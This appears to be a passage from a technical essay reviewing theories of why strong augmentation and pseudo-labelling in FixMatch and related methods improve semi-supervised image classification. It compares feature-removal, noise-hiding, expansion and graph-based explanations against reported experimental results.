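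SA-FixMatch beat FixMatch in all seven rows, by between 0.36 and 1.54 points. Each difference alone is weak evidence. The supervised baseline on STL-10 with 250 labels scored 44.06% here and 38.83% in the longer main experiment, so a change in the training schedule may affect scores more than the square's position does.

### Adding SA-CutOut to other methods

SA-CutOut can also replace the random square in FlexMatch, FreeMatch, Dash and SoftMatch. Li and colleagues report these accuracies over three runs:

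| Method | STL-10, 40 labels: CutOut | SA-CutOut | CIFAR-100, 400 labels: CutOut | SA-CutOut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexMatch | 72.13 ± 5.66 | 75.91 ± 5.59 | 59.65 ± 1.14 | 60.16 ± 1.06 |
| FreeMatch | 75.29 ± 1.29 | 77.91 ± 2.01 | 58.44 ± 1.92 | 59.12 ± 1.69 |
| Dash | 67.51 ± 1.47 | 78.41 ± 1.91 | 48.56 ± 2.16 | 50.24 ± 1.82 |
| SoftMatch | 78.55 ± 2.90 | 84.04 ± 4.67 | 60.16 ± 2.22 | 60.69 ± 1.95 |

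SA-CutOut did better in all eight comparisons, but most of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The exception is Dash on STL-10, which gained almost 11 points. This is odd because the original Dash discards strong views with a high loss, and SA-CutOut should produce more of those. The conflict disappears if the experiments used the modified Dash from the proof, but there is still no obvious reason why Dash should gain six times as much as FixMatch.

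### What the heatmaps show

All of these experiments measure accuracy, and a network can become more accurate without learning new features. It might respond more consistently to the features it already uses, or separate the classes more cleanly. To look at features more directly, Li and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to networks trained on CIFAR-100 by each of the three methods. For a bicycle, the supervised network's heatmap highlighted the front wheel, while the FixMatch and SA-FixMatch heatmaps covered both wheels. For a bus, the FixMatch heatmap missed the passenger compartment, while the SA-FixMatch heatmap covered both the compartment and the front.

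These pictures fit the theory, but they are only a few examples. Li and colleagues don't count how many regions each network uses over the whole test set, so we can't tell how typical the bicycle and the bus are.

The bicycle is also a poor example of a second feature. In the theory, a filter that has learned wheels responds to both the front and back wheels, so highlighting both requires only one learned feature. The bus is a better example, because its front and its passenger compartment look different.

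The evidence for SA-FixMatch is also partly circular, because SA-CutOut uses Grad-CAM to choose what to mask. Training therefore discourages the network from depending on any single region that Grad-CAM highlights, which almost guarantees a more spread-out heatmap, whether or not the network would still recognise a bus from its compartment alone. A better test would be to cover the front of the bus and check whether the prediction stays the same. All three networks would have to be tested on the same covered images, and even then FixMatch would have an advantage because it trained on images partly covered by squares.

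### Other ways of hiding what a network uses

The idea of removing whatever a network relies on is older than FixMatch, and several groups arrived at it for different reasons. Park, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Dropout for Supervised and Semi-Supervised Learning*, applied it inside the network. Their semi-supervised version makes one prediction with a random dropout mask εˢ and a second with a mask ε that is chosen to disagree with the first as much as possible, subject to

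(1/H) ‖εˢ − ε‖ ≤ δ

where H is the number of units in the layer and δ limits how far the two masks can differ. Without this limit, the second mask could disconnect the layer altogether. To find the mask, the algorithm estimates each unit's effect by multiplying its activation by the gradient, then changes the most influential units first. Training penalises the disagreement between the two predictions, so no labels are necessary.

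Park and colleagues describe the result as a mask on the features that contribute most, which gives neglected filters a chance to learn. This is very close to the argument made seven years later for SA-CutOut. They report the best semi-supervised results in their comparisons on MNIST and CIFAR-10. When they examined the trained networks, they found sparser activity than with ordinary dropout. This is compatible with the networks having learned more features, but it isn't evidence that they did.

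Researchers in image segmentation have come closer to observing this directly. *Object Region Mining with Adversarial Erasing* (2017) describes a way to outline objects using only image-level labels. A classifier trained on photographs of dogs first relies on the head. After the researchers erase the head from the images and retrain the classifier, it relies on the body. They repeat this until no informative region is left, then combine the erased regions to outline the dog.

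So a real deep network does start using another part of the object when the first one is erased, at least when it has the true label and the erasure is permanent. Whether one network ends up using both the head and the body is a separate question that the outlining method doesn't need to answer. The next region also may not belong to the dog. According to *Find it if You Can* (2020), which uses a related erasing method, attention often starts to spread to background that is highly correlated with the object.

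The most recent related method is Token-Aware FixMatch, introduced in *Token-Aware Representation Augmentation for Fine-Grained Semi-Supervised Learning* (He, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that FixMatch overfits to its early confident predictions and neglects other informative features. Token-Aware FixMatch works on tokens, the vectors that represent small pieces of an image inside the network. It weakens the tokens that contributed most to a confident prediction, without removing them completely, then perturbs, rearranges and enriches the remaining tokens. The paper reports higher accuracy than earlier semi-supervised methods when labels are scarce, on CIFAR-100, STL-10, and datasets of bird species and car models.

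This is encouraging for the general idea, but the design both weakens a token and rearranges and enriches the others. The second change is itself a form of strong augmentation, and the gain could come from that. Weakening a token may also achieve little if the network is very confident, because the weakened feature can still be enough for the right answer.

The assumption that each class has several sufficient features is less plausible for bird species and car models than for classes as different as cars and cats. Two similar bird species may differ in a single marking, and masking it would leave nothing to tell them apart. If suppressing the most influential tokens is what helps on these datasets, then either the assumption holds more widely than one would guess, or the method helps for a different reason.

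### Planted features

When a network learns from photographs, nobody knows exactly which features it has learned, so researchers have to infer them from heatmaps. Adding a known feature to the images avoids this problem. In *MaskTune*, Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) trained a network to sort handwritten digits into two groups, 0–4 and 5–9. They put a small blue square in the top left corner of 99% of the training images in the first group and 1% of those in the second. After ordinary training, the heatmap showed that the network relied only on the square.

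They then used a variant of Grad-CAM to score how important each pixel was, and masked the pixels that scored more than two standard deviations above the image's mean. A lower cut-off masked too much of the image, and a higher one too little. They trained the network on the masked images for one more epoch.

One test set contained the original digits, with no squares. The other had the square on every digit from 5 to 9 and on none from 0 to 4, so a network that relied on the square would get almost everything wrong. MaskTune was far more accurate on both sets than ordinary training. It was also clearly more accurate than a version that masked a random area, so the position of the mask mattered.

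This is a much better test of feature learning than any of the FixMatch experiments, because the researchers know what the first feature is, know that the mask can remove it without touching the digit, and can tell from their test images which feature the network uses. But the experiment is supervised, so every masked image kept its true label, whereas FixMatch would have to take its target from a network that uses only the blue square.

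Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues also found that training on masked images for more than one epoch, or with a large learning rate, made the network forget features it had already learned. The theory doesn't account for this. In its small network, masking the wheel leaves the wheel filters almost unchanged, but deep networks share weights between features. FixMatch is partly protected because the wheel remains visible in many of its strong views and in the labelled images. SA-FixMatch masks the most important region of every confident image for 32 epochs, so it must depend more on the labelled images to keep the old feature.

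*Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (2020) seems to be the closest study that uses planted features and unlabelled images. It considers a misleading feature that predicts the label in the labelled data but not in the unlabelled data. Training a network on its own predictions can then make it stop relying on that feature if the classes are well separated and the initial classifier is reasonably accurate. The study doesn't test whether hiding one useful feature in the strongly augmented view makes the network learn another.

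Nobody appears to have published an experiment on FixMatch itself that plants two sufficient features in unlabelled images, lets a network learn one of them, and then measures whether training on strong views teaches it the other.

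## Does strong augmentation do the same when every image has a label?

A network needs the label "car" to learn the headlight from a photograph of a car with a hidden wheel, and a person's label would work at least as well as a pseudo-label. Supervised training with CutOut should therefore teach a network both features rather than the wheel alone. Two papers with overlapping authors disagree about whether it does.

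### Two papers, two answers

In an appendix to their 2024 paper on FixMatch, Li and colleagues argue, for two reasons, that CutOut hardly changes what a network learns from labels. First, CutOut acts from the start of training, before the network has learned any feature that CutOut could remove, so an image of a car with its wheel hidden gets no special weight. Second, CutOut rarely removes a whole feature, so nearly all labelled photographs still show both features of their class. The network therefore still learns only one feature per class.

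To check this, they removed CutOut from both kinds of training on STL-10 with 40 labels:

| | Without CutOut | With CutOut |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 22.88% | 23.98% |
| FixMatch | 53.64% | 68.30% |

FixMatch's gain of almost 15 points is much larger than the variation between its runs in the main experiment, but the baseline's gain of 1.1 points is not. However, a network with 23% accuracy on ten classes can hardly have learned even one feature per class, so the baseline is a poor test of whether CutOut makes a network learn a second. CutOut also accounts for only part of FixMatch's lead over the baseline. Without it, FixMatch still led by 31 points, about 70% of its lead with CutOut.

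Four of the five authors reached a different conclusion in February 2025, in *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization*. Li and colleagues study the same small network and the same kind of images, all with labels. With some probability π, augmentation weakens one randomly chosen feature of an image to a strength C₁ below 0.4 and leaves the other unchanged. They prove that the network then learns both features of every class, as in their earlier theorem for FixMatch.

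The limit of 0.4 is also the greatest strength that a stray feature can have in a multi-view image. Suppose every learned feature has a Φ of 10. If the wheel in a photograph of a car has dropped to a strength of 0.3 and a trace of a cat's eye has a strength of 0.4, the car score is 3 and the cat score is 4. Doubling every Φ makes them 6 and 8, so the network can't correct the mistake by responding more strongly to the features it already uses, and has to learn the headlight. This partly answers the worry that a very confident network learns nothing from a half-covered wheel, but only for photographs with strong stray features.

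The 2025 paper also reports test accuracy for the networks VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 trained with every image labeled. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes with 500 training images each.

| Augmentation | CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-16 | Tiny-ImageNet, DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.69% | 73.75% | 50.65% | 62.28% |
| Colour jittering | 64.20% | 74.34% | 51.12% | 62.92% |
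| CutOut | 66.86% | 77.60% | 54.56% | 64.63% |
| Random cropping | 69.27% | 77.83% | 56.22% | 65.32% |
| MixUp | 67.41% | 75.55% | 54.93% | 64.93% |
| CutMix | 71.53% | 79.24% | 59.13% | 68.20% |

CutOut alone raised accuracy by between two and four points, so it clearly does something for supervised training when labels are plentiful.

### How many photographs lose a feature?

The two papers assume very different chances that the same operation removes a feature. With 100 classes and features that occupy two patches each, the estimate in the 2024 paper is 0.00000004. The 2025 paper requires a chance of at least one over some power of log k, where k is the number of classes. If that power is two, the minimum for 100 classes is 0.047, about a million times larger than the 2024 estimate. For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-100, the 2024 estimate implies that practically none loses a feature,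 while the 2025 minimum implies that about 2,400 are missing one at any given time.

The later assumption is much closer to what CutOut does. A 16-pixel square hides all of a six-pixel wheel at 12% of the square's possible positions. It hides more than 60% of the wheel at about 21% of them, which brings the strength below 0.4 if strength is proportional to the visible area.

The 2024 paper's point about timing doesn't support its argument either, because supervised training continues after the network has learned the wheel, and CutOut keeps masking. In the earlier example of 1,000 labelled cars, the average push towards the headlight fell to 0.013 once the network had learned the wheel. If CutOut hides the wheel in 120 of those photographs, each of the 120 contributes a push of about 0.9, and the average rises to about 0.117. This is the second phase of FixMatch with true labels in place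 of pseudo-labels.

The number of labels does separate the two experiments. The proof that supervised training misses a feature allows only slightly more single-view images than there are classes, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the limit is about 10 for STL-10 and about 100 for CIFAR-100. If CutOut hides the learned feature in 12% of photographs, it creates about five single-view images from 40 labelled ones, which is within the limit, but about 6,000 from 50,000, which is far above it. Drawing new squares on every pass has a limited effect on this comparison, because although each of the 40 photographs will appear without its learned feature at some point, the network still has only four backgrounds per class to memorise.

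The assumptions do contradict each other, and the 2024 paper is probably right about small labelled sets for the wrong reason. CutOut removes features often enough, but 40 photographs are too few for the network to learn from what remains. This explanation relies on comparing experiments that used different datasets and networks. Neither paper tests it directly by varying the number of labels with and without CutOut.

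### Are the gains due to new features?

Higher accuracy doesn't show that CutOut taught the supervised networks a second feature. Random cropping beat CutOut in all four columns of the table. Li and colleagues count cropping as feature removal because it discards whatever lies outside the frame, but their paper on FixMatch treats a random crop as weak augmentation that changes nothing. A slight crop can hardly remove more features than a square that covers a quarter of the picture, so cropping probably helps in some other way, and CutOut might too.

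Allen-Zhu and Li's ensembles are evidence against a strong reading of the 2025 theorem. The networks in these ensembles trained on fully labeled data with CutOut, yet each still seems to have missed features that the others learned.

The result for MixUp doesn't match its theorem well. In the model, blending in a second image lowers the strength of the image's own features by up to C₂ and raises that of stray features by up to C₃. The network still learns only one feature per class, but it responds to that feature more strongly, by a factor of at least

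0.6 / (0.6 − C₂ − C₃)

When C₂ and C₃ are both 0.2, this factor is 3. The stronger response helps on images with extra noise but leaves accuracy on ordinary test images unchanged. In the experiments, however, MixUp raised ordinary test accuracy by 1.8 to 4.3 points. Either the real test images count as noisy in the theorem's sense, or MixUp also does something the model leaves out.

MixUp did better than CutOut in three of the four columns when every image had a label, but much worse as the strong view in Sohn and colleagues' FixMatch experiments. MixUp's blending weakens both features but hides neither, so we would expect this difference if hiding a feature matters more for unlabelled images than for labelled ones.

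### Making rare features common

Shen and colleagues argue that augmentation helps because some features are rare, such as those of cows that face left. Their model has two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and K features. One patch of each image contains a single feature v multiplied by y, and feature k appears in a fraction ρₖ of the images. Another patch contains random noise that differs from image to image and has typical length σ.

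A network can fit an image by learning its feature or by memorising its noise, and whichever happens first removes the gradient for the other. By Shen and colleagues' estimate, learning feature k takes a time proportional to 1/ρₖ. Memorising takes a time proportional to n/σ^q, where n is the number of training images and q is a power of at least 3 in the activation function. Ignoring constants, the network learns the feature if

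nρₖ > σ^q

The left side is the number of training images that show the feature. If σ^q is 100, a network trained on 950 cows facing right and 50 facing left learns to recognise only the right-facing ones. Adding a mirrored copy of every photograph raises both counts to 1,000.

In the theorem without augmentation, the network fits every training image but misclassifies about half of the test images with rare features. If half of the images have rare features, as in Shen and colleagues' own example, the overall test error is about 25%. When augmentation turns every feature into all the others, the error is close to zero. Both results apply when the network first fits the whole training set. Shen and colleagues note that the network might still learn the rare features with longer training, although the gradients are small by then.

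Two of their experiments support this view of augmentation. In one, they built CIFAR-10 training sets of 50,000 images, mixing originals with altered copies that stayed fixed throughout training. When at least half the images were originals, an altered copy improved accuracy almost as much as a new photograph. Each original in those sets had at most one copy, which seems too few to teach a network to ignore small shifts in general.

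In the other experiment, each image was a row of 15 pixels with the feature at one pixel and noise everywhere else. Shen and colleagues took a set in which the feature appeared equally often at each position, then added examples with the feature at the third pixel. Unless the noise was very strong, accuracy stayed the same or fell, so a feature in a new position can act like a new feature even in a convolutional network, which should handle shifts well.

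This is a good explanation of why crops and flips help supervised training, and it may also explain why cropping helps more than CutOut. It doesn't explain why CutOut helps, because CutOut never turns one feature into another.

### Hiding the noise instead

Oh and Yun (2024), in *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning*, adapt this model to CutOut. In their theory, CutOut helps because it hides the background, which is almost the opposite of the feature-removal account.

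Each image again has one patch with a feature. A second patch contains strong noise, and all the others contain weaker noise. Features can be common, rare or extremely rare. Early in training, the network's response to a feature grows in proportion to the number of images that show it. Its response to a noise patch grows in proportion to the squared length of that patch. The theorems assume this order of learning speeds, with illustrative numbers:

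| What the network can learn | Speed |
|---|---|
| Common feature, in 500 images | 500 |
| Strong noise in one image | 50 |
| Rare feature, in 20 images | 20 |
| Weak noise in one image | 5 |
| Extremely rare feature, in 2 images | 2 |

Without augmentation, the network learns the common feature and then memorises the strong noise in the other 22 images. Once it fits those images, their gradients vanish, so it never learns the rare feature. CutOut sometimes hides the strong noise while leaving the feature visible. With eight patches and a mask that covers two, 6 of the 28 possible masks do this, or 21%. In those copies, only weak noise remains alongside the rare feature, so the network learns the feature rather than the noise. It still doesn't learn the extremely rare feature, because there are too many patches of weak noise for CutOut to hide them all.

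The theorems give the test accuracy of each method, up to a tiny error:

- without augmentation, 1 − ½ × (share of images with rare or extremely rare features)
- with CutOut, 1 − ½ × (share of images with extremely rare features)
- with CutMix, 1

If 80% of images have common features, 15% rare and 5% extremely rare, the predicted accuracies are 90% without augmentation, 97.5% with CutOut and 100% with CutMix. The results for no augmentation and CutOut hold for very long training, which makes them stronger than those of Shen and colleagues. Oh and Yun found the predicted pattern in a simulation with 300 images and the same shares. The network learned only common features without augmentation, common and rare ones with CutOut, and all three kinds with CutMix. The simulation didn't meet all the conditions of the theorems, so the pattern may hold more widely.

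CutMix cuts a region out of one image, pastes it into another and mixes the two labels in proportion to area. An image that is three quarters dog and one quarter cat is labelled 75% "dog" and 25% "cat", regardless of which parts of the animals it shows. Oh and Yun prove that when a network fits these mixtures with the lowest possible loss, every patch of an image contributes the same amount to the output, whether the patch contains a common feature, an extremely rare one or noise. The network therefore learns every feature, but it also memorises noise, which might do harm on real photographs.

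They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with every label. Accuracy was 95.16% with crops and flips, rising to 96.05% with CutOut and 96.29% with CutMix. To look for rare features, they trained on a tenth of the images and examined the mistakes on the rest, using a published score that is lower for images that are harder to classify. The misclassified images had an average score of 0.687 without augmentation, 0.679 with CutOut and 0.670 with CutMix. They take this as a sign that CutOut and CutMix teach harder features. But any improvement that fixes the easier mistakes first would also lower the average, so the scores are weak evidence of how the improvement came about.

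### Does it matter what the square covers?

In Oh and Yun's model, hiding the feature doesn't help the network learn, because nothing else in the image predicts the label. The network can fit a copy with the feature hidden only by memorising its noise, and the theorem shows that it fits every masked copy. In the feature-removal model, hiding the background is what doesn't help, because the network is already confident about a car whose wheel is visible. An experiment could distinguish the two models by placing the masking squares only on objects or only on backgrounds in labelled photographs.

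The evidence on aimed masks doesn't settle this. Aiming made no difference in DeVries and Taylor's tests with labels but helped in FixMatch, and this contrast favours the feature-removal explanation. However, a network that has memorised a photograph's background may also depend on that background for its prediction, in which case an aimed square would cover the noise, as Oh and Yun recommend.

This second possibility is less likely for unlabelled photographs, at least when the network first trains on them, because it can then recognise them only by features it has learned from other images. For the same reason, the noise-removal theory doesn't carry over easily to FixMatch. An unlabelled image in Oh and Yun's model shows only one feature. If the network hasn't learned that feature, it can't give the image a confident pseudo-label, so FixMatch discards it. If it has, there is no second feature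 for it to learn from the image.

Both effects could occur in the same labelled dataset. CutOut would hide a learned feature in some photographs and a distinctive background in others, and the network would gain from each. We can't tell from test accuracy how much each effect contributes.

### What unlabelled photographs add

The clearest advantage of unlabelled photographs is their number. STL-10 has 105,000 training images. If CutOut hides the learned feature in 12% of them, the network can learn another feature from about 12,600 images at any one time, compared with about five of the 40 labelled photographs. Memorising 12,600 backgrounds is much harder than learning one new feature per class. If the network can label most of the images correctly, this could explain why CutOut added 15 points to FixMatch and only one to the baseline.

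The CIFAR-10 results of Xie and colleagues suggest the same thing. When every image was labelled, CutOut reduced the error by about a fifth, and Oh and Yun's accuracies imply almost the same reduction. When most of the images were unlabelled, CutOut halved the error. The fully labelled networks had less to gain because they had already seen the true label of every image.

Unlabelled photographs also enter training later. FixMatch uses one only after the network recognises it confidently, so the network has always learned a feature before strong augmentation removes it. Supervised training with CutOut also ends up hiding features the network has already learned, so the order alone is a smaller advantage than the 2024 paper suggests. The order probably matters more when labels are few. By the time a network has learned the wheel from 40 labelled photographs, it may also have memorised their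 backgrounds, and hiding the wheel then produces almost no loss. An unlabelled car is new to the network, which can recognise it only by the wheel, so hiding the wheel produces a larger loss.

True labels also let a network learn from images in which it recognises nothing. It can learn to detect headlights from such a photograph if the label is "car", whereas FixMatch would discard the same photograph without its label.

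FixMatch almost doubled the baseline's accuracy even when its only unlabelled images were the 40 labelled photographs, so the gain did not come from having more images or new ones.

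## What else could explain the gain from unlabelled data?

Older explanations of why unlabelled data help are based on how the images of a class lie relative to one another, and don't involve features. The simplest is the cluster assumption, which holds that the boundaries between classes run through regions where data are sparse. If photographs of cars form one dense cluster and photographs of cats another, a network can find the gap between them from unlabelled photographs, and needs only a few labels to tell which cluster is which.

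Without some assumption of this kind, unlabelled data can be worthless. For example, if points are spread evenly along a line and the class changes at an unknown position, unlabelled points don't help us locate the change, however many we collect. More generally, *Minimax Lower Bounds for Realizable Transductive Classification* (2016) shows that if nothing links the distribution of the inputs to their labels, there are always cases where semi-supervised learning has no advantage over a supervised method. In the feature-removal theory, the link is that a car's wheel and headlight usually appear in the same photograph.

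### How much can unlabelled data add?

Țifrea, Yüce and colleagues (2023), in *Can semi-supervised learning use all the data effectively?*, calculated the value of unlabelled data in a case that suits the cluster assumption. The data form two round clouds in d dimensions, one per class, and the classifier separates them with a flat boundary. Each cloud has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and its centre lies at a distance s from the midpoint between the two. With n_l labelled and n_u unlabelled examples, the lowest excess error that a method can guarantee is proportional to the following, except in the hardest cases:

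- with labelled examples only, d / (s·n_l)
- with unlabelled examples, plus a few labels to name the two sides, d / (s³·n_u)
- with both, d / (s·n_l + s³·n_u)

Excess error is the error above that of the best possible boundary. All three expressions omit constants and the same factor, exp(−s²/2).

In the last expression, one unlabelled example counts for s² labelled ones. If s = 0.5, then 2,000 unlabelled examples are worth 500 labelled ones, and 20 labelled examples bring the total to 520. If the constants are equal, the excess error is 26 times smaller than with the labels alone, but only about 4% smaller than if we found the boundary from the unlabelled examples and used the labels just to name the sides. Combining the two sources helps most when they are worth the same, and even then the excess error is only half what either would give alone.

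Țifrea and colleagues conclude that no semi-supervised method can improve on the error rates of both supervised and unsupervised learning at once, though it can reduce the error by a constant factor. Such gains occurred in their experiments on real data, where both self-training (fitting a classifier to pseudo-labels) and a weighted average of the supervised and unsupervised classifiers could beat supervised and unsupervised learning alone.

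This limit doesn't directly apply to FixMatch. The two clouds differ in only one direction, so there is no second feature to learn. FixMatch also has information that the clouds lack, because a person chose alterations that keep an image's class the same.

The cluster assumption is also hard to use directly with photographs. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and even similar photographs are far apart in the space those numbers define. For earlier methods based on the assumption, the number of unlabelled examples needed grew exponentially with the dimension of the space.

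### How neighbours correct wrong pseudo-labels

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, use altered copies to link images to one another. Two images are neighbours if some alteration of one comes very close to some alteration of the other. Let V be a group of images from class i, P_i(V) the share of the class it makes up, and N(V) the group together with all its neighbours. The class satisfies (a, c)-expansion if

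P_i(N(V)) ≥ min(c · P_i(V), 1) for every group V with P_i(V) ≤ a

In words, every small group has a neighbourhood at least c times its own size. A second condition, separation, is that alterations can turn at most a small share μ of images into images of another class.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible images of cars and the expansion factor is 6. The pseudo-labels are "car" for 900 of them and "truck" for the other 100. Those 100 and their neighbours make up at least 600 images, so at least 500 of the neighbours have the correct pseudo-label. A network that treats neighbours alike can't classify the 100 images as trucks without also classifying those 500 as trucks, which would contradict at least 500 pseudo-labels, while classifying every image as a car would contradict only 100.

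The network might keep only some of the errors. If it calls 20 of the 100 mislabelled cars trucks, those 20 and their neighbours make up at least 120 images. At most 100 of these have a wrong pseudo-label, so the network must also misclassify at least 20 with a correct one. It then matches 20 wrong pseudo-labels but contradicts 20 correct ones, so it agrees with the pseudo-labels no more often than if it made no errors. With any more errors, it would contradict more correct pseudo-labels than it matches wrong ones. At this limit the network misclassifies 40 cars, so the error has fallen from 10% to 4%.

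The theorem states this in general for a network that best balances fitting the pseudo-labels against consistency:

error of the network ≤ 2/(c − 1) · error of the pseudo-labels + 2c/(c − 1) · μ

The bound requires an expansion factor above 3, because at 3 the first fraction equals 1 and the bound doesn't guarantee any improvement. It also requires that fewer than a third of the pseudo-labels in each class are wrong. A neighbourhood can't be larger than the whole class, so if a third of a class has wrong pseudo-labels, that group can't expand more than threefold.

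With 250 CIFAR-10 labels, the supervised baseline has an error of about 40%, so its error on at least one class must exceed the limit of a third in Wei and colleagues' theorem. The theorem therefore doesn't apply if the baseline labels every image. FixMatch's threshold removes some of these errors by leaving some images without a pseudo-label. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) extends the expansion argument to such images, which can also benefit from correctly labelled neighbours. However, Wei and colleagues' theorem covers a single round with fixed pseudo-labels, while FixMatch renews them at every step. Neither this theorem nor the feature-removal theorem explains the size of FixMatch's gain.

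### Evidence for expansion

Expansion is a condition on all possible images of a class. The training images themselves are usually too far apart to be neighbours, so a network that learns to be consistent on them must also be consistent on images it has never seen. Wei and colleagues prove that deep networks can do this without an exponential number of images, provided they can separate the classes by a large margin. They assume that training finds the best network and don't analyse how gradient descent would find it. Li and colleagues object that such theories treat the network as a black box. Treating it that way also lets the theorem cover deep networks, which the feature-removal proof does not cover.

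Wei and colleagues tested expansion on images from BigGAN, a network that can generate an unlimited supply of them. They trained a classifier on ten broad classes, such as dogs and trucks, and it misclassified 6.26% of the generated images. For each of 200 new images per class, they searched for a near-copy that the classifier got wrong. They found one for 20% of the images, differing from the original by about 2.4% of the brightness range per pixel. The misclassified images therefore had a neighbourhood about 3.2 times their own size, just above the required 3.

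Self-training with a consistency penalty then reduced the error to 4.31%. An expansion factor of 3.2 would guarantee only that the error falls to about 5.7%, even with perfect separation. As the theory predicts, the network corrected misclassified images more often when they were closer to the correctly classified image where the search had started. But the experiment measured the neighbourhood of one large group of errors, whereas expansion has to hold for every small group.

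The penalty in this experiment used adversarial perturbations, which are too small to cover a wheel or a headlight. Wei and colleagues also added this penalty to pseudo-label training in six tests where the labelled and unlabelled images came from different datasets. Accuracy rose in all six, by between 0.3 and 19.1 percentage points, although each figure comes from a single run. Consistency can therefore improve on pseudo-labels without visibly removing anything from the image. But a small perturbation can still weaken a network's response to a feature, so these tests don't completely rule out the other explanation.

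### How many labels does a graph need?

Oberman (2026), in *Fast Rates for Semi-Supervised Learning via Data-Augmentation Graph Regularization*, uses the connections between images to bound the number of labels needed. Each image in the unlabelled pool is a node in a graph, and two images are more strongly connected if both are likely to arise as altered versions of the same original. The method fits class scores to the labelled images and penalises different scores for connected images, so labels spread along the connections.

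With n_L labelled images, the bound is

expected error ≤ C/n_L + R_DA

where R_DA is proportional to the total strength of the connections between images of different classes, adjusted for how well connected each image is. The usual supervised rate is 1/√n_L, at which cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many labels. At the rate 1/n_L it takes only ten times as many, as long as R_DA is negligible.

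The fast rate depends on how well augmentation connects the images within each class. When R_DA is close to zero, the graph splits into q connected pieces, each containing a single class, and C grows in proportion to q. The pieces must have similar sizes, or the rate slows towards √(q/n_L). The training loss must also be convex, not change too steeply, and keep a clear gap between correct and incorrect scores.

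The number of pieces affects how many labels are needed. Suppose we label 40 images at random and each label spreads perfectly through its own piece. If ten classes form ten equal pieces, on average only 1.5% of images are in a piece without a label. If each class instead breaks into five equal pieces, making 50 in total, the average rises to 45%. Augmentation that joins the pieces of a class therefore reduces the number of labels needed, but augmentation that joins different classes increases R_DA.

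The rate comes from Johnson and Zhang's 2007 result on graph learning, which Oberman applies to augmentation. In an artificial graph with 6,000 nodes and ten equal classes, removing one label changed the prediction for that node by an amount proportional to 1/n_L, as the proof requires. Connections between classes raised the training loss in line with R_DA but caused no classification errors once every node had a label, so the bound may be too pessimistic about them.

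The test on photographs is less informative because the graph method reached about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with roughly 2,000 labels, and so did an ordinary linear classifier that used the same pretrained network without the graph.

Oberman's bound also covers only the images in the given pool, and the method is quite different from FixMatch. It has no pseudo-labels or threshold, and the graph stays fixed during training. The bound can explain why a few labels suffice once the images of a class are connected, but it doesn't cover how FixMatch learns a representation of the images during training.

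### Do copies of different photographs overlap?

Both theories depend on alterations that make different images of a class more alike. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2025) gives the example of two cars whose photographs look alike once a crop leaves only a tyre. The paper studies contrastive learning, which uses no labels and trains a network to produce similar representations for two altered copies of one image and different representations for copies of different images. If altered copies of two cars look alike, training on them also makes the representations of the two cars more similar.

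Zhang and colleagues measured links between CIFAR-10 images in a pretrained network's description of them, because similarity of content is hard to measure in pixels. With crops that kept at least 99% of the image, most images had no links to others, and a linear classifier on the descriptions learned from those crops reached 25% accuracy. With crops that kept anywhere from 8% to 100%, accuracy was 75%, and 96.4% of the links joined images of the same class. With crops that kept only 1% to 3%, accuracy fell to 29%, and 87.6% of the links joined images of different classes.

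Altered copies of different photographs seem to overlap very little at the level of pixels. For each CIFAR-10 class, *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (Saunshi, Ash and colleagues, 2022) trained a network to identify which of the 5,000 training photographs an altered copy came from. The network was right more than 99.5% of the time on new copies, even with the full set of alterations that contrastive learning normally uses.

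This is a problem for the graph-based theory. If no two photographs are connected, the graph has as many pieces as photographs, and the bound isn't useful until nearly all the photographs have labels. It matters less for expansion, because two training photographs can be linked through images that aren't in the training set.

Saunshi and colleagues then removed any remaining overlap by adding a few "hash pixels" to each photograph. These look like random specks but identify the photograph in every altered copy. A ResNet-18, a convolutional network, still learned representations that were good for classification. Two other architectures, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, classified images at close to chance, although they achieved a much lower contrastive loss. So whether contrastive learning works without overlap in the pixels depends on the network.

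The convolutional network may have succeeded because it is insensitive to the specks, in which case it can still represent two photographs similarly. *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* (HaoChen and Ma, 2022) proves a similar result, that a network of limited capacity recovers the groupings that suit its architecture and misses many others in the data. This makes the overlap theories more plausible but also harder to test, because the overlap then depends on the network whose success it is supposed to explain.

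### Where the explanations disagree

Label spreading requires altered copies of different images to overlap, while feature removal requires the strong view to lose features the network uses. Hiding a car's wheel can meet both conditions, because it removes a learned feature and makes the picture look more like a photograph of a car from the front. Most results on FixMatch therefore fit either explanation. For example, stronger augmentation removes more features and also increases the overlap between copies of different images.

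Both ideas can also be traced to co-training, a 1998 method that needs two separate sets of features, each sufficient to predict the label. For a web page, these could be the words on the page and the links that point to it. A classifier that uses one set supplies labels for a classifier that uses the other. FixMatch does something similar within one network if it labels a car by its wheel and then learns to use the headlight. A 2005 analysis of co-training introduced a version of the expansion condition.

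SA-FixMatch's advantage with a four-pixel square seems to support feature removal, because such a small square hardly makes two photographs overlap. But Wei and colleagues' theory could also explain the advantage, since they count an image as inconsistent if any permitted alteration changes its predicted class, and a square over the most influential region is more likely to do that than a randomly placed one. By the same reasoning, adversarial perturbations should work well in FixMatch, but they did badly in Sohn and colleagues' imperfect comparison.

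A clearer test would use artificial cars with a wheel, a headlight and a background pattern unique to each image. The network would start out recognising cars by their wheels but mistaking the few dirty wheels for truck wheels. Researchers would then train it with one of two strong augmentations:

| Strong augmentation | Feature removal predicts | Label spreading predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Hides the wheel but keeps the unique pattern, so no two images overlap | The network learns the headlight | No reason to expect improvement |
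| Blurs the wheel and erases the pattern, so clean and dirty wheels look alike | The headlight remains unlearned | The network stops mistaking dirty wheels for truck wheels |

Testing on images with only a headlight would measure the first effect, and testing on images with only a dirty wheel would measure the second. Both effects could be real.

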